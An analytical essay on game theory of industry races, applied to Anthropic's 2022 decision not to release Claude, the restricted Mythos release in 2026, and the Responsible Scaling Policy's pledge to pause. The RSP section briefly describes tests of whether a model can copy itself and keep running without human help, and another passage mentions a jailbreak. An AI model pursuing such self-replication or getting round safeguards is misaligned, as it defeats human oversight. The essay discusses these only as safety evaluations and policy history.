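# Moving first at a cost to change an industry's bad equilibrium, and when failure justifies joining the race

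## What a bad industry equilibrium is and how one firm could change it

Firms in an industry sometimes keep up a practice that all of them would like to end. A ticket seller that alone shows its full price, fees included, looks more expensive than sellers that add the fees at the last step. An AI company that spends an extra six months testing a model loses ground to companies that don't. Any of these firms could still adopt the better practice first, accept the disadvantage, and hope that its rivals follow, as they sometimes do. If they don't, the firm's managers have to choose between continuing alone and competing by the industry's prevailing rules, which in AI is called joining the race.

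Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A dominant strategy is the choice that gives a player the best result whatever the others do. An industry is in a bad equilibrium when no firm can gain by changing its conduct alone, but all would be better off if they all changed.

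This is also called an inadequate equilibrium, a phrase from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. One of his examples is the classified-ads site Craigslist. If a better site called Danslist existed, buyers and sellers would all gain by moving there together. But each group goes where the other already is, so whoever moves first finds "an empty parking lot". Yudkowsky used the phrase more narrowly than the definition above, for cases like Craigslist where the better state would also be stable once people reached it. He found it unsurprising that people fail to reach a better state that would collapse as soon as each person pursued his own interest. The wider definition covers both kinds of case, and a firm that moves first has very different prospects in each.

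### Two firms, two games

Each of two firms, A and B, can compete or restrain itself, for example by testing for longer or showing the full price. The numbers below are the firms' payoffs, with A's first, and include everything each firm's decision-makers care about, which may be danger to the public as well as profit.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B competes |
|---|---|---|
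| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A competes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by competing and 3 by restraining. If B competes, A gets 1 by competing and 0 by restraining. So competing is dominant for A and, by symmetry, for B. The only equilibrium is for both to compete, which gives them 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both restraining.

If A moves first and publicly restrains itself, B will compete, because 4 is better than 3, and A will get 0. If A's managers think one step ahead, they will compete from the start and get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces this version to David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second will not help today, because he expects no help tomorrow from a neighbour whose harvest is already in, and both lose their crops.

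Change the payoffs a little and the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A competes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here, each firm does best by matching the other. If the other firm shows restraint, restraint yields 4 and competing yields 3. If the other competes, competing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Neither firm therefore has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, but an industry can stay in the worse equilibrium for years.

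A visible first move works in this game. Once B sees A restrain, B again chooses between payoffs of 4 and 3, but this time the 4 comes from restraint, so B restrains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sequential stag hunt only a paragraph because rational players should have no trouble with it.

Moving first is harder in real industries, for two reasons that the table leaves out. First, B does not respond at once. A loses 2 for each year it restrains alone (it gets 0 instead of 2) and gains 2 for each year of joint restraint (it gets 4 instead of 2), so, leaving discounting aside, it takes a year of joint restraint to make up for each year of waiting. Second, A can reverse its decision. A hunter who has set off for the deer on day one cannot undo that choice, but a firm can drop a policy in an afternoon, and B's managers know this, so they are back to guessing what A will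 do.

Small facts decide which game people are in. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so the game is a stag hunt. If each has a full set of oars and a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, either will row whether or not the other does. Without the dinner, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma. Firms have no payoff table to consult, so they can disagree about which game they are playing, as people do about the AI labs. The title of the online essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives a hopeful answer to the general question of which game people are usually in.

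### How much trust, and how much patience

Suppose the firms in the stag hunt have to choose at the same time, or that neither can see what the other is really doing. A then has to act on a belief. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper they wrote at OpenAI, give the general rule: restrain if the expected payoff from restraining, given the probability *p* that the rival restrains, is higher than the expected payoff from competing. With the numbers above,

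4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which comes down to 3*p* ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A has to be at least two-thirds sure of B. At even odds, restraining is worth 2 on average and competing 2.5, so a firm with no idea what its rival will do competes. Game theorists say that competing is "risk-dominant" here, though it is not dominant. The same two-thirds returns when A has moved first but could go back on it: B should follow only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will stay.

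More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the result for everybody else by competing, A needs to be about 90 per cent sure that each will not compete. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

Most of the results in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) are discouraging. In populations that adapt gradually, with small random errors, nearly everyone hunts hare nearly all of the time. An exception is a group in which one central member deals with everybody else and changes strategy much less often than they do. If everyone is hunting hare and this member switches to stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag within two rounds. The reverse happens if the central member switches back. So a first mover is more likely to tip an industry if other firms watch it closely and it is slow to change its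 mind, but such a firm also does more damage when it gives up.

The prisoner's dilemma has its own escape, which runs through patience. Let the two firms play the first table again and again, and let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth today, on a scale from 0 to 1. (One can also read it as the chance that there will be a next round.) Suppose each firm restrains until the other competes, and from then on competes for good. A firm that keeps restraining gets 3 every round:

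3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that breaks ranks gets 4 once and 1 ever after:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

A company that values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's easily clears the one-third threshold, provided that its rivals notice within a year or so when it breaks ranks. But a patient firm also needs to trust its rival. Skyrms points out that repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt but does not solve it. Firms choose between starting with restraint and always competing, and always competing remains an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, a firm should start with restraint only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). That is one third at δ = 0.6 but under 6 per cent at δ = 0.9, because a failed attempt loses 1 in a single round, while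 a successful one gains 2 in every round afterwards.

All this assumes that the players do not know which round is the last. If they do, they will compete in that round whatever happened earlier, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in experiments do not start competing until near the end, but the result is still a problem for AI. Askell and colleagues observe that if AI progress is fast enough, development may resemble a game played once more than one played repeatedly. A lab that expects the next model to settle the race has no reason to worry about retaliation in later rounds.

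### Four ways a first move could work

A firm that goes first can change what its rivals expect, change what they stand to gain, prove that the practice is feasible, or give lawmakers a model to copy. One move may have several of these effects at once, but these effects fail to occur for different reasons.

A stag hunt requires only a change in expectations. Trust can build on itself, since each firm that shows more trust gives the next firm reason to do the same, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that signals of good practice from AI companies could start this kind of feedback. But any firm can announce good intentions. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that a costly signal between states reassures the other side only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A signal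 can be costly without meeting this condition. A firm with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would gladly give up 1 or 2 units of payoff to lure its rival into restraint, because being the only firm competing raises its payoff from 1 to 4.

Even an honest signal of a firm's intentions can become outdated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage, and a sincere one might change its mind or lose office to people with other aims. The paper is about states, but companies also replace their chief executives, and a firm that promises restraint while far from the frontier has not yet faced the temptation to break that promise.

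Changing payoffs is a stronger remedy, because it can work in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Customers may prefer the careful firm, good engineers may want to work there, and investors may see less risk of a scandal. But raising the careful firm's payoff is not enough to make its rival follow. Suppose loyal customers raise the lone restrainer's payoff in the first table from 0 to 1.5. A now does better to restrain even when B competes, since 1.5 beats 1. But B still gets 4 by competing and only 3 by following A, so A gains a niche without changing the rest of the industry. B will follow only if its payoff from competing drops below 3, which means A must win customers and recruits whose loss hurts B.

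Some theoretical work supports the hope that this happens. When Skyrms and a colleague let the players in their model learn whom to deal with, stag hunters found one another and prospered, and the hare hunters gradually copied them, so long as players changed partners faster than they changed strategies. This sorting may be weak in AI, because buyers can hardly tell how safe a complex model is, as Askell and colleagues point out, and they will not pay extra for safety they cannot see.

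Proof that a practice is feasible can correct a firm's mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, which the tables assume everyone knows. Suppose the stag hunt table is correct, but B's managers believe that restraint would cripple the product, so they estimate the payoff from joint restraint at 2.5 instead of 4. They will compete even if A shows restraint, because they expect 3 from competing and only 2.5 from restraint. With their estimates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If A adopts the practice and its product still sells, B can correct its estimate and copy A's methods without paying to develop them. A demonstration can also backfire because of who gives it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Velcro shoes, which caught on first with small children and the elderly because they had the most trouble with laces. Other adults then didn't want to be seen wearing them.

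The appeal to lawmakers does not depend on any rival's goodwill. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 for competing makes restraint the dominant strategy for both firms. A legislature can write such a rule more easily when a working firm already does what the rule would require. The first mover also has a motive to ask for the rule, since it would bind the rivals that are undercutting it. Outside enforcement may also determine whether an industry's own scheme works. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has the better reputation. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

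### Going back to competing

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a firm that gives up on restraint returns to its dominant strategy. Competing was the better choice for the firm before, during and after its attempt at restraint, whatever it learned about its rivals, so the attempt was either a gift to others or a mistake.

In a stag hunt, no strategy is dominant. Competing is the best reply to rivals who compete, so a firm that goes back to competing is predicting that its rivals will compete too. That prediction may be right, but it may also be too early. If B was about to follow A's lead, A gives up a payoff of 4 for one of 3, and B now has good reason to compete as well. If B does compete, an outside observer can't distinguish this from a case in which A's prediction was right.

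The repeated dilemma is different again. There the threat to go back to competing is part of what makes restraint worth a rival's while, but only if the rival knew of it in advance. A firm that restrains unconditionally for three years and then abruptly stops has punished its rivals without ever having deterred them. (Models of AI races that add a chance of disaster complicate the choice further, because the firm that rejoins the race then bears part of a risk that it helps to raise.)

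Nobody can directly observe the payoffs in a real industry, so the evidence has to come from the cases. Most of it comes from asking what the firm gave up by moving first, who followed, and what would have happened if it hadn't moved.

A first move that costs a firm nothing gives rivals little reason to revise their beliefs, and its failure is weak evidence about whether restraint can spread. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies to AI a scheme from international relations that divides costs into four kinds. A public commitment ties a firm's hands and costs it something only if it breaks its word. Money put into testing facilities is sunk from the start. Continuing verification is paid for in instalments, and some upfront outlays shrink over time as the firm earns them back. For an AI company, the largest cost may instead be a lost lead, which doesn't appear in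 the accounts.

It can be hard to tell whether a rival has followed the first mover. Restraint comes in degrees, and a rival may copy a policy's wording but leave out the costly part. A rival that adopts the practice because a new law requires it has not shown that it would have done so to match the first mover. If no rival follows, the game may still have been a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals may have preferred to follow if the first mover kept going, but doubted that it would.

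The evidence is usually weakest on what would have happened if the firm had not moved first. Rivals sometimes adopt a practice for their own reasons, at about the time they would have anyway, and the first firm gets the credit. A move that no one copied may still have delayed something worse by a few months. Telling whether the move made a difference requires a comparison with similar firms that never saw it, a record of the order in which firms made their decisions, or documents that record why a rival changed course.

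## Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release its own. The company was about a year old at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he and six senior colleagues resigned because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. Amodei now cites the unreleased chatbot as evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. The decision is an odd example of a costly first move because hardly anyone outside the company could see that it was holding back.

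### The sequence of events

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, that training finished in the summer, when the company had roughly 50 employees. The team was in awe of what it had made. Amodei found it hard to decide whether to release the chatbot, and chose more internal testing instead. Outsiders know the arguments inside the company only from later accounts.

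OpenAI had similar projects. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026, describes a team building a "super-assistant" and a co-founder, John Schulman, working separately on a chat interface. Managers had considered launching in March 2023, alongside OpenAI's next model, GPT-4. But in mid-November 2022, staff got orders to ship a chatbot within about two weeks, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

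Claude had some outside users before its general release on 14 March 2023. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT* dates a closed beta to late 2022, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) names Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo among the companies that tried the model early.

### Reasons given then and later

Anthropic published its explanation on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude and more than three months after ChatGPT came out. It wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it was deploying Claude now because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warns that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but the passage on Claude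 doesn't mention a race or a cost.

Later accounts emphasize other reasons for the decision. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023), written after several weeks inside the company, attributes it to employees' fear of misuse. In Perrigo's profile, the motive is to avoid triggering a race, and Amodei says of the decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but "it's not totally clear-cut." In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race.

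By February 2026, Amodei was giving the risk of an arms race as the main reason for the decision. In a podcast interview, transcribed as The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had feared that such a race would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said "the world probably gained a few months". The interviewer had just told him that people distrust companies that claim to do good, so he had a strong reason to present the decision in the most flattering way.

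The accounts are compatible, since a small company can worry about misuse, odd behaviour and a race at once. But the document closest to the events supports the claim that Anthropic did not want to be the one to show the public what such a model could do, which is narrower than the claim the 2026 interview supports.

After ChatGPT's release, the company's leaders argued for being in the market. Ben Mann, another co-founder, told Roose in 2023 that he hoped for a "safety race" in which each company boasts that its model is the safest. Amodei told Roose that if Anthropic never released anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones. Both arguments are hard to reconcile with withholding Claude in 2022, and neither man seems to have thought the company should make that decision again.

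### What the delay cost

Perrigo wrote that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but showed no calculation. One rough way to estimate the cost is to compare what investors put into OpenAI and Anthropic after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Anthropic raised a reported $300 million in a February 2023 round led by Google, according to *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* (2023), or about one thirty-third as much.

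Most of that gap probably has other causes. OpenAI was older and better known, and it had signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft before Amodei left. Anthropic also probably could not have served a popular chatbot in the summer of 2022. When it launched, it said that it had spent several months building the capacity to serve its models. It was also slow to offer consumers a product, even after the race had begun. In March 2023 organisations had to request access to Claude, and engineers were still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface when Roose visited a few weeks before the July launch of Claude 2.

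Some of the loss was temporary. Reuters reported that Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, then pulled ahead in late 2025 after an update to its coding tool. In February 2026, Amodei's interviewer put the company's value at around $380 billion. The exception is the consumer market, where Amodei thinks Anthropic "probably ceded the lead." OpenAI still earns much of its revenue from people who pay for ChatGPT.

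How much we can infer about Anthropic's intentions from the decision depends on what Amodei expected to lose, which was surely less than the "billions" estimated in hindsight. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised OpenAI too, according to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, and nobody at Anthropic could have counted on a chatbot gaining more than 30 million users in two months. Anthropic knowingly gave up some fame, some revenue and an easier time with investors, which was still a lot for a company of 50 people.

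### Whether it bought any time

If Anthropic had released Claude when it was finished, about three months before ChatGPT, the rush would presumably have started then, so Amodei's estimate of a "few months" is about right. The decision could not have delayed the rush much longer than that, since OpenAI launched in November anyway.

The answer changes if we compare what happened with a world in which Anthropic had no chatbot or had kept it completely secret. In the comments on Anthropic's March 2023 statement on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, one participant guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about a demo of Claude. The commenter put the probability at about 30 per cent, considered this the most likely of many possible explanations, and named no source.

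There was already some evidence for part of it. A month earlier, Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, had described a sudden order at OpenAI in mid-November to release a chatbot fast. According to Willison's summary of that column, the main motive was to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The 2026 Reuters report names Anthropic, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November and led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order a competing product as quickly as possible.

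These are anonymous recollections of events more than three years old, and they concern rumours, so the detail about a demo remains a guess. They also bear mainly on timing. OpenAI had most of the pieces of a chatbot and meant to release one at some point. Still, if the four people are right, the unreleased Claude brought ChatGPT forward by around three and a half months, from March 2023 to the end of November 2022. That is about as much time as Anthropic's restraint had saved. (The March date was only under consideration, and launches slip, so the true figure could be larger or smaller. OpenAI might also have hurried because of a rumour about somebody else.)

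Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this was unfair to Anthropic, because it was OpenAI that launched ChatGPT. The participant ranked what a lab can do from least to most harmful: build nothing, build something and keep it completely secret, build something that competitors learn about, show it off in public demos, or release it with hype. Anthropic fell in the middle, which seems a fair judgment of its conduct, but the ranking doesn't settle whether the lab's existence sped up the race.

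### Google's hesitation

Google was holding back too. It had presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but by late 2022 the public could try it only in narrow demonstrations. After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that wrong answers put the reputation of a company like Google at greater risk than a start-up's. Google was not unusual. Capelouto (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT one year anniversary* that technology companies had worked on advanced models behind the scenes for years.

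In the summer of 2022 at least three companies had chatbots or the makings of one, and none had launched. Google was protecting its reputation, OpenAI was waiting for GPT-4, and only Anthropic, by its own account, was trying not to start a race. The situation therefore only resembled the good equilibrium of the stag hunt. The companies had no agreement and no way of checking one another's plans, so a rumour was enough to end the delay.

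Google had been cautious, but within weeks of ChatGPT's launch it declared a "code red" and rushed to prepare its own chatbot, Bard, which it released in March 2023. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy. Amodei seems to have been right about how the first popular chatbot would affect the industry, but Anthropic could not prevent someone else from launching it by holding back Claude.

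### Restraint that rivals cannot see

In the stag hunt, firm B follows firm A because it sees A restrain itself. But in November 2022, OpenAI's managers heard only that a competitor had a chatbot. From outside, a company that has decided to wait looks like one that is about to launch, since both have a model and no product. Altman acted as if a launch were coming. With the payoffs used earlier, anyone less than two-thirds sure that Anthropic would wait should have done the same.

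*Beneficence Signaling* judges a signal by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. Silence is very easy to fake, because every company with an unfinished product is also not releasing it. An explanation afterwards is clearer but comes too late for a rival to respond by waiting. A CSET report did count Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, with the cost spread over time, and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT. But the report came out in October 2023, eleven months after that launch. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board, and the comparison reportedly annoyed Altman.

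Anthropic could have announced in the summer of 2022 that it had a powerful chatbot and would not be the first to release one. But knowing that something works is a large part of what a competitor needs to build it, so the announcement might have started the race it was meant to prevent. Telling OpenAI and Google privately would have revealed less, though it is hard to say whether they would have believed Anthropic, given that many OpenAI employees took Amodei's departure as a rebuke.

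Even a visible delay might not have been enough. Anthropic was in effect waiting until somebody else launched, and that rule restrains only the company that follows it and ends as soon as one rival launches. Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo, and said he wanted to change the industry so that the dilemma would disappear. If his comparison is right, OpenAI would have launched even knowing that Anthropic would wait, because a company gains most from launching when its rivals hold back.

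### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier?

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This sentence caused trouble a year later, because some people had read it, together with things they had heard in conversation, as a commitment not to push the frontier. A commenter on LessWrong reported in 2023 that an employee had described the aim as staying near the front of the pack, so that the company's research would be relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. The commenter already suspected that Claude was ahead of any public model.

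Anthropic's plans seemed to have grown in 2023. According to a leaked fundraising document that Roose mentions, the company wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the strongest systems of the day. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model on the market, and critics accused the company of breaking its word.

The argument that followed was largely over what people remembered. Critics said Anthropic's leaders had given early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only second-best models. One employee, who joined in 2023 but had been closely involved in the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed, had basically never heard this until Claude 3 came out. A critic replied that another employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee then saw that person's exact words in private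 and disputed the critic's summary. The first employee said that people at Anthropic had certainly talked about thinking carefully before releases, but as a matter of strategy, and had always been clear that they were not making commitments. Other defenders complained that the whole case was based on a few people's impressions of talks with Amodei and one offhand line in a blog post. The critics' best answer was that many people had formed the same impression from different sources, and that this was why the release surprised them.

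Both sides may remember correctly. People who want a promise can easily mistake a statement of intent for one, and a company that benefits from the mistake has little reason to correct it. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic's philosophy had always been that "we try not to make too many promises", and that its stated goal was to stay on the frontier. Either way, the supposed policy was useless for influencing other labs. OpenAI and Google could hardly have relied on it if people close to Anthropic could not agree on whether it existed.

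*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defence posted during the dispute, argues that the release did good regardless of any promises made. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors would expect it to have great pricing power and would fund it accordingly. With several comparable companies, they can't tell who will win and expect competition to reduce profits, so they split the same money and each company gets perhaps a third of it. This assumes that a close contest does not attract more money in total, and there has been little evidence for that since ChatGPT's release. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected about $1 billion for frontier models trained in 2024 and $10 billion for the generation after. Costs might have risen under a monopoly too, but a monopolist could have moved more slowly.

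The post also addresses the objection that having more companies at the frontier makes an agreement to stop less likely. It argues that no agreement was likely anyway, so any pause would have to come from governments. That was reasonable in March 2024. The argument has looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when Altman and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down together. A joint slowdown would require trusting each additional company at the frontier.

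### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release, this time openly. It published a 244-page system card for the model, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before less responsible developers had something equivalent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

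Rivals could now see what Anthropic had, what it was withholding and why, and the partner companies could check some of this themselves. Anthropic was also in a stronger position than in 2022. It described Mythos as the most capable model it had developed, and a company in the lead can wait for a while and still be first. That makes the restraint easier to keep up but less of a sacrifice. The sacrifice is smaller still because a long public document about a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising.

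The US government reacted first. Axios credits the disclosure with prompting the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

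Anthropic soon felt the effects itself. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, which Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, called the most powerful model in the world. The model was offline by that Friday, after the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access. The letter was apparently prompted by concern about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which were both available again on 1 July.

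IDC (2026), a market research firm, described the episode as one of contested facts, improvised authority and too little time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's unpredictability and described it as part of a longer dispute between the administration and the company. That dispute makes it hard to tell how much officials were responding to the model and how much to Anthropic.

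OpenAI, a rival, later initially restricted access to its model GPT-5.6, but according to Lawfare it did so at the government's request. This is what one would expect if Anthropic's disclosure worked by prompting the government to act, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have followed Anthropic's example by choice.

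## The pledge to pause: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Hardly anyone could see Anthropic's restraint in 2022, but its next attempt to go first was public. On 19 September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It was the first AI company to publish such a policy. Over the next three years, eleven other companies and several legislatures adopted parts of the idea, but Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026.

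### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to the risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep going without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3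 model.

Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained or stored a model of that level, and deployment measures before anyone used it. At ASL-3, containment mostly meant security strong enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy the model only after leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

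Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods.) It wanted the tests to go off early, while the model was still about a factor of six short of the real threshold. What happened next depended on the safeguards:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and go on training.
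2. If they weren't, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive.
3. After a false alarm, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
4. After a real warning, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its executives would consider deleting them.

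The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

The pledge did not depend on what other AI companies did. Anthropic could imagine loosening it only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe by scaling recklessly. Anthropic added in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would still be unacceptable for its own models to pose one. Such a pledge could by itself win over rivals in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

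### METR's escape clause

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised Anthropic on the policy when METR was still called ARC Evals. A week after the RSP came out, it published its own account of what such policies should contain, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR worried, among other things, that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, which might leave the world worse off than if nobody had made any promises.

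Its remedy was an escape clause. A company could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

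The clause made the pledge conditional, so a careful company no longer had to fear being the only one to stop. It was hard to abuse because a company that wanted to escape its limits for commercial reasons would have to announce that its own product was an immediate catastrophic danger, which could alarm customers and invite regulation. However, the company could avoid that announcement by rewriting the policy instead of invoking the clause.

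METR described voluntary promises as a first step and a testbed for later rules, and did not expect them to be enough. Paul Christiano, who had supplied much of the original idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that if the risk was large, regulation was the most realistic approach.

Anthropic widened its own exception in version 2.0 of the RSP, in October 2024. The earlier trigger was a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Now it was enough that another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that one more unsafe developer would add little risk. It would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.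 Version 2.0 thus kept a milder form of METR's admission but dropped the condition that the company first exhaust the alternatives.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Few people noticed, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, still opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

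### What other companies and lawmakers copied

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, many AI companies agreed to write such a policy. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had one.

Lawmakers followed with requirements of their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027, and the European Union has a similar requirement in the code of practice under its AI Act. Illinois has gone further with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual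 independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

Anthropic (2026) lists all but the Illinois law as successes of the RSP, and says that encouraging such transparency rules was exactly what it had set out to do. But what spread was mainly the practice of writing and publishing a framework, not a binding pause. In Seoul the companies did agree that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces the promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that no law had come close to requiring a pause under certain circumstances, or even specific ambitious safeguards. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow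 down much unilaterally.

One safeguard of intermediate cost did partly spread. Several companies now run filters, similar to Anthropic's, that block help with biological weapons. The filters cost money and annoy legitimate users, but they don't stop a company from training its next model.

Anthropic's RSP was the first such framework, and many companies modelled theirs on it, according to Williams and Freund. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong review that is otherwise critical of the company, calls the RSP a likely "substantial catalyst".

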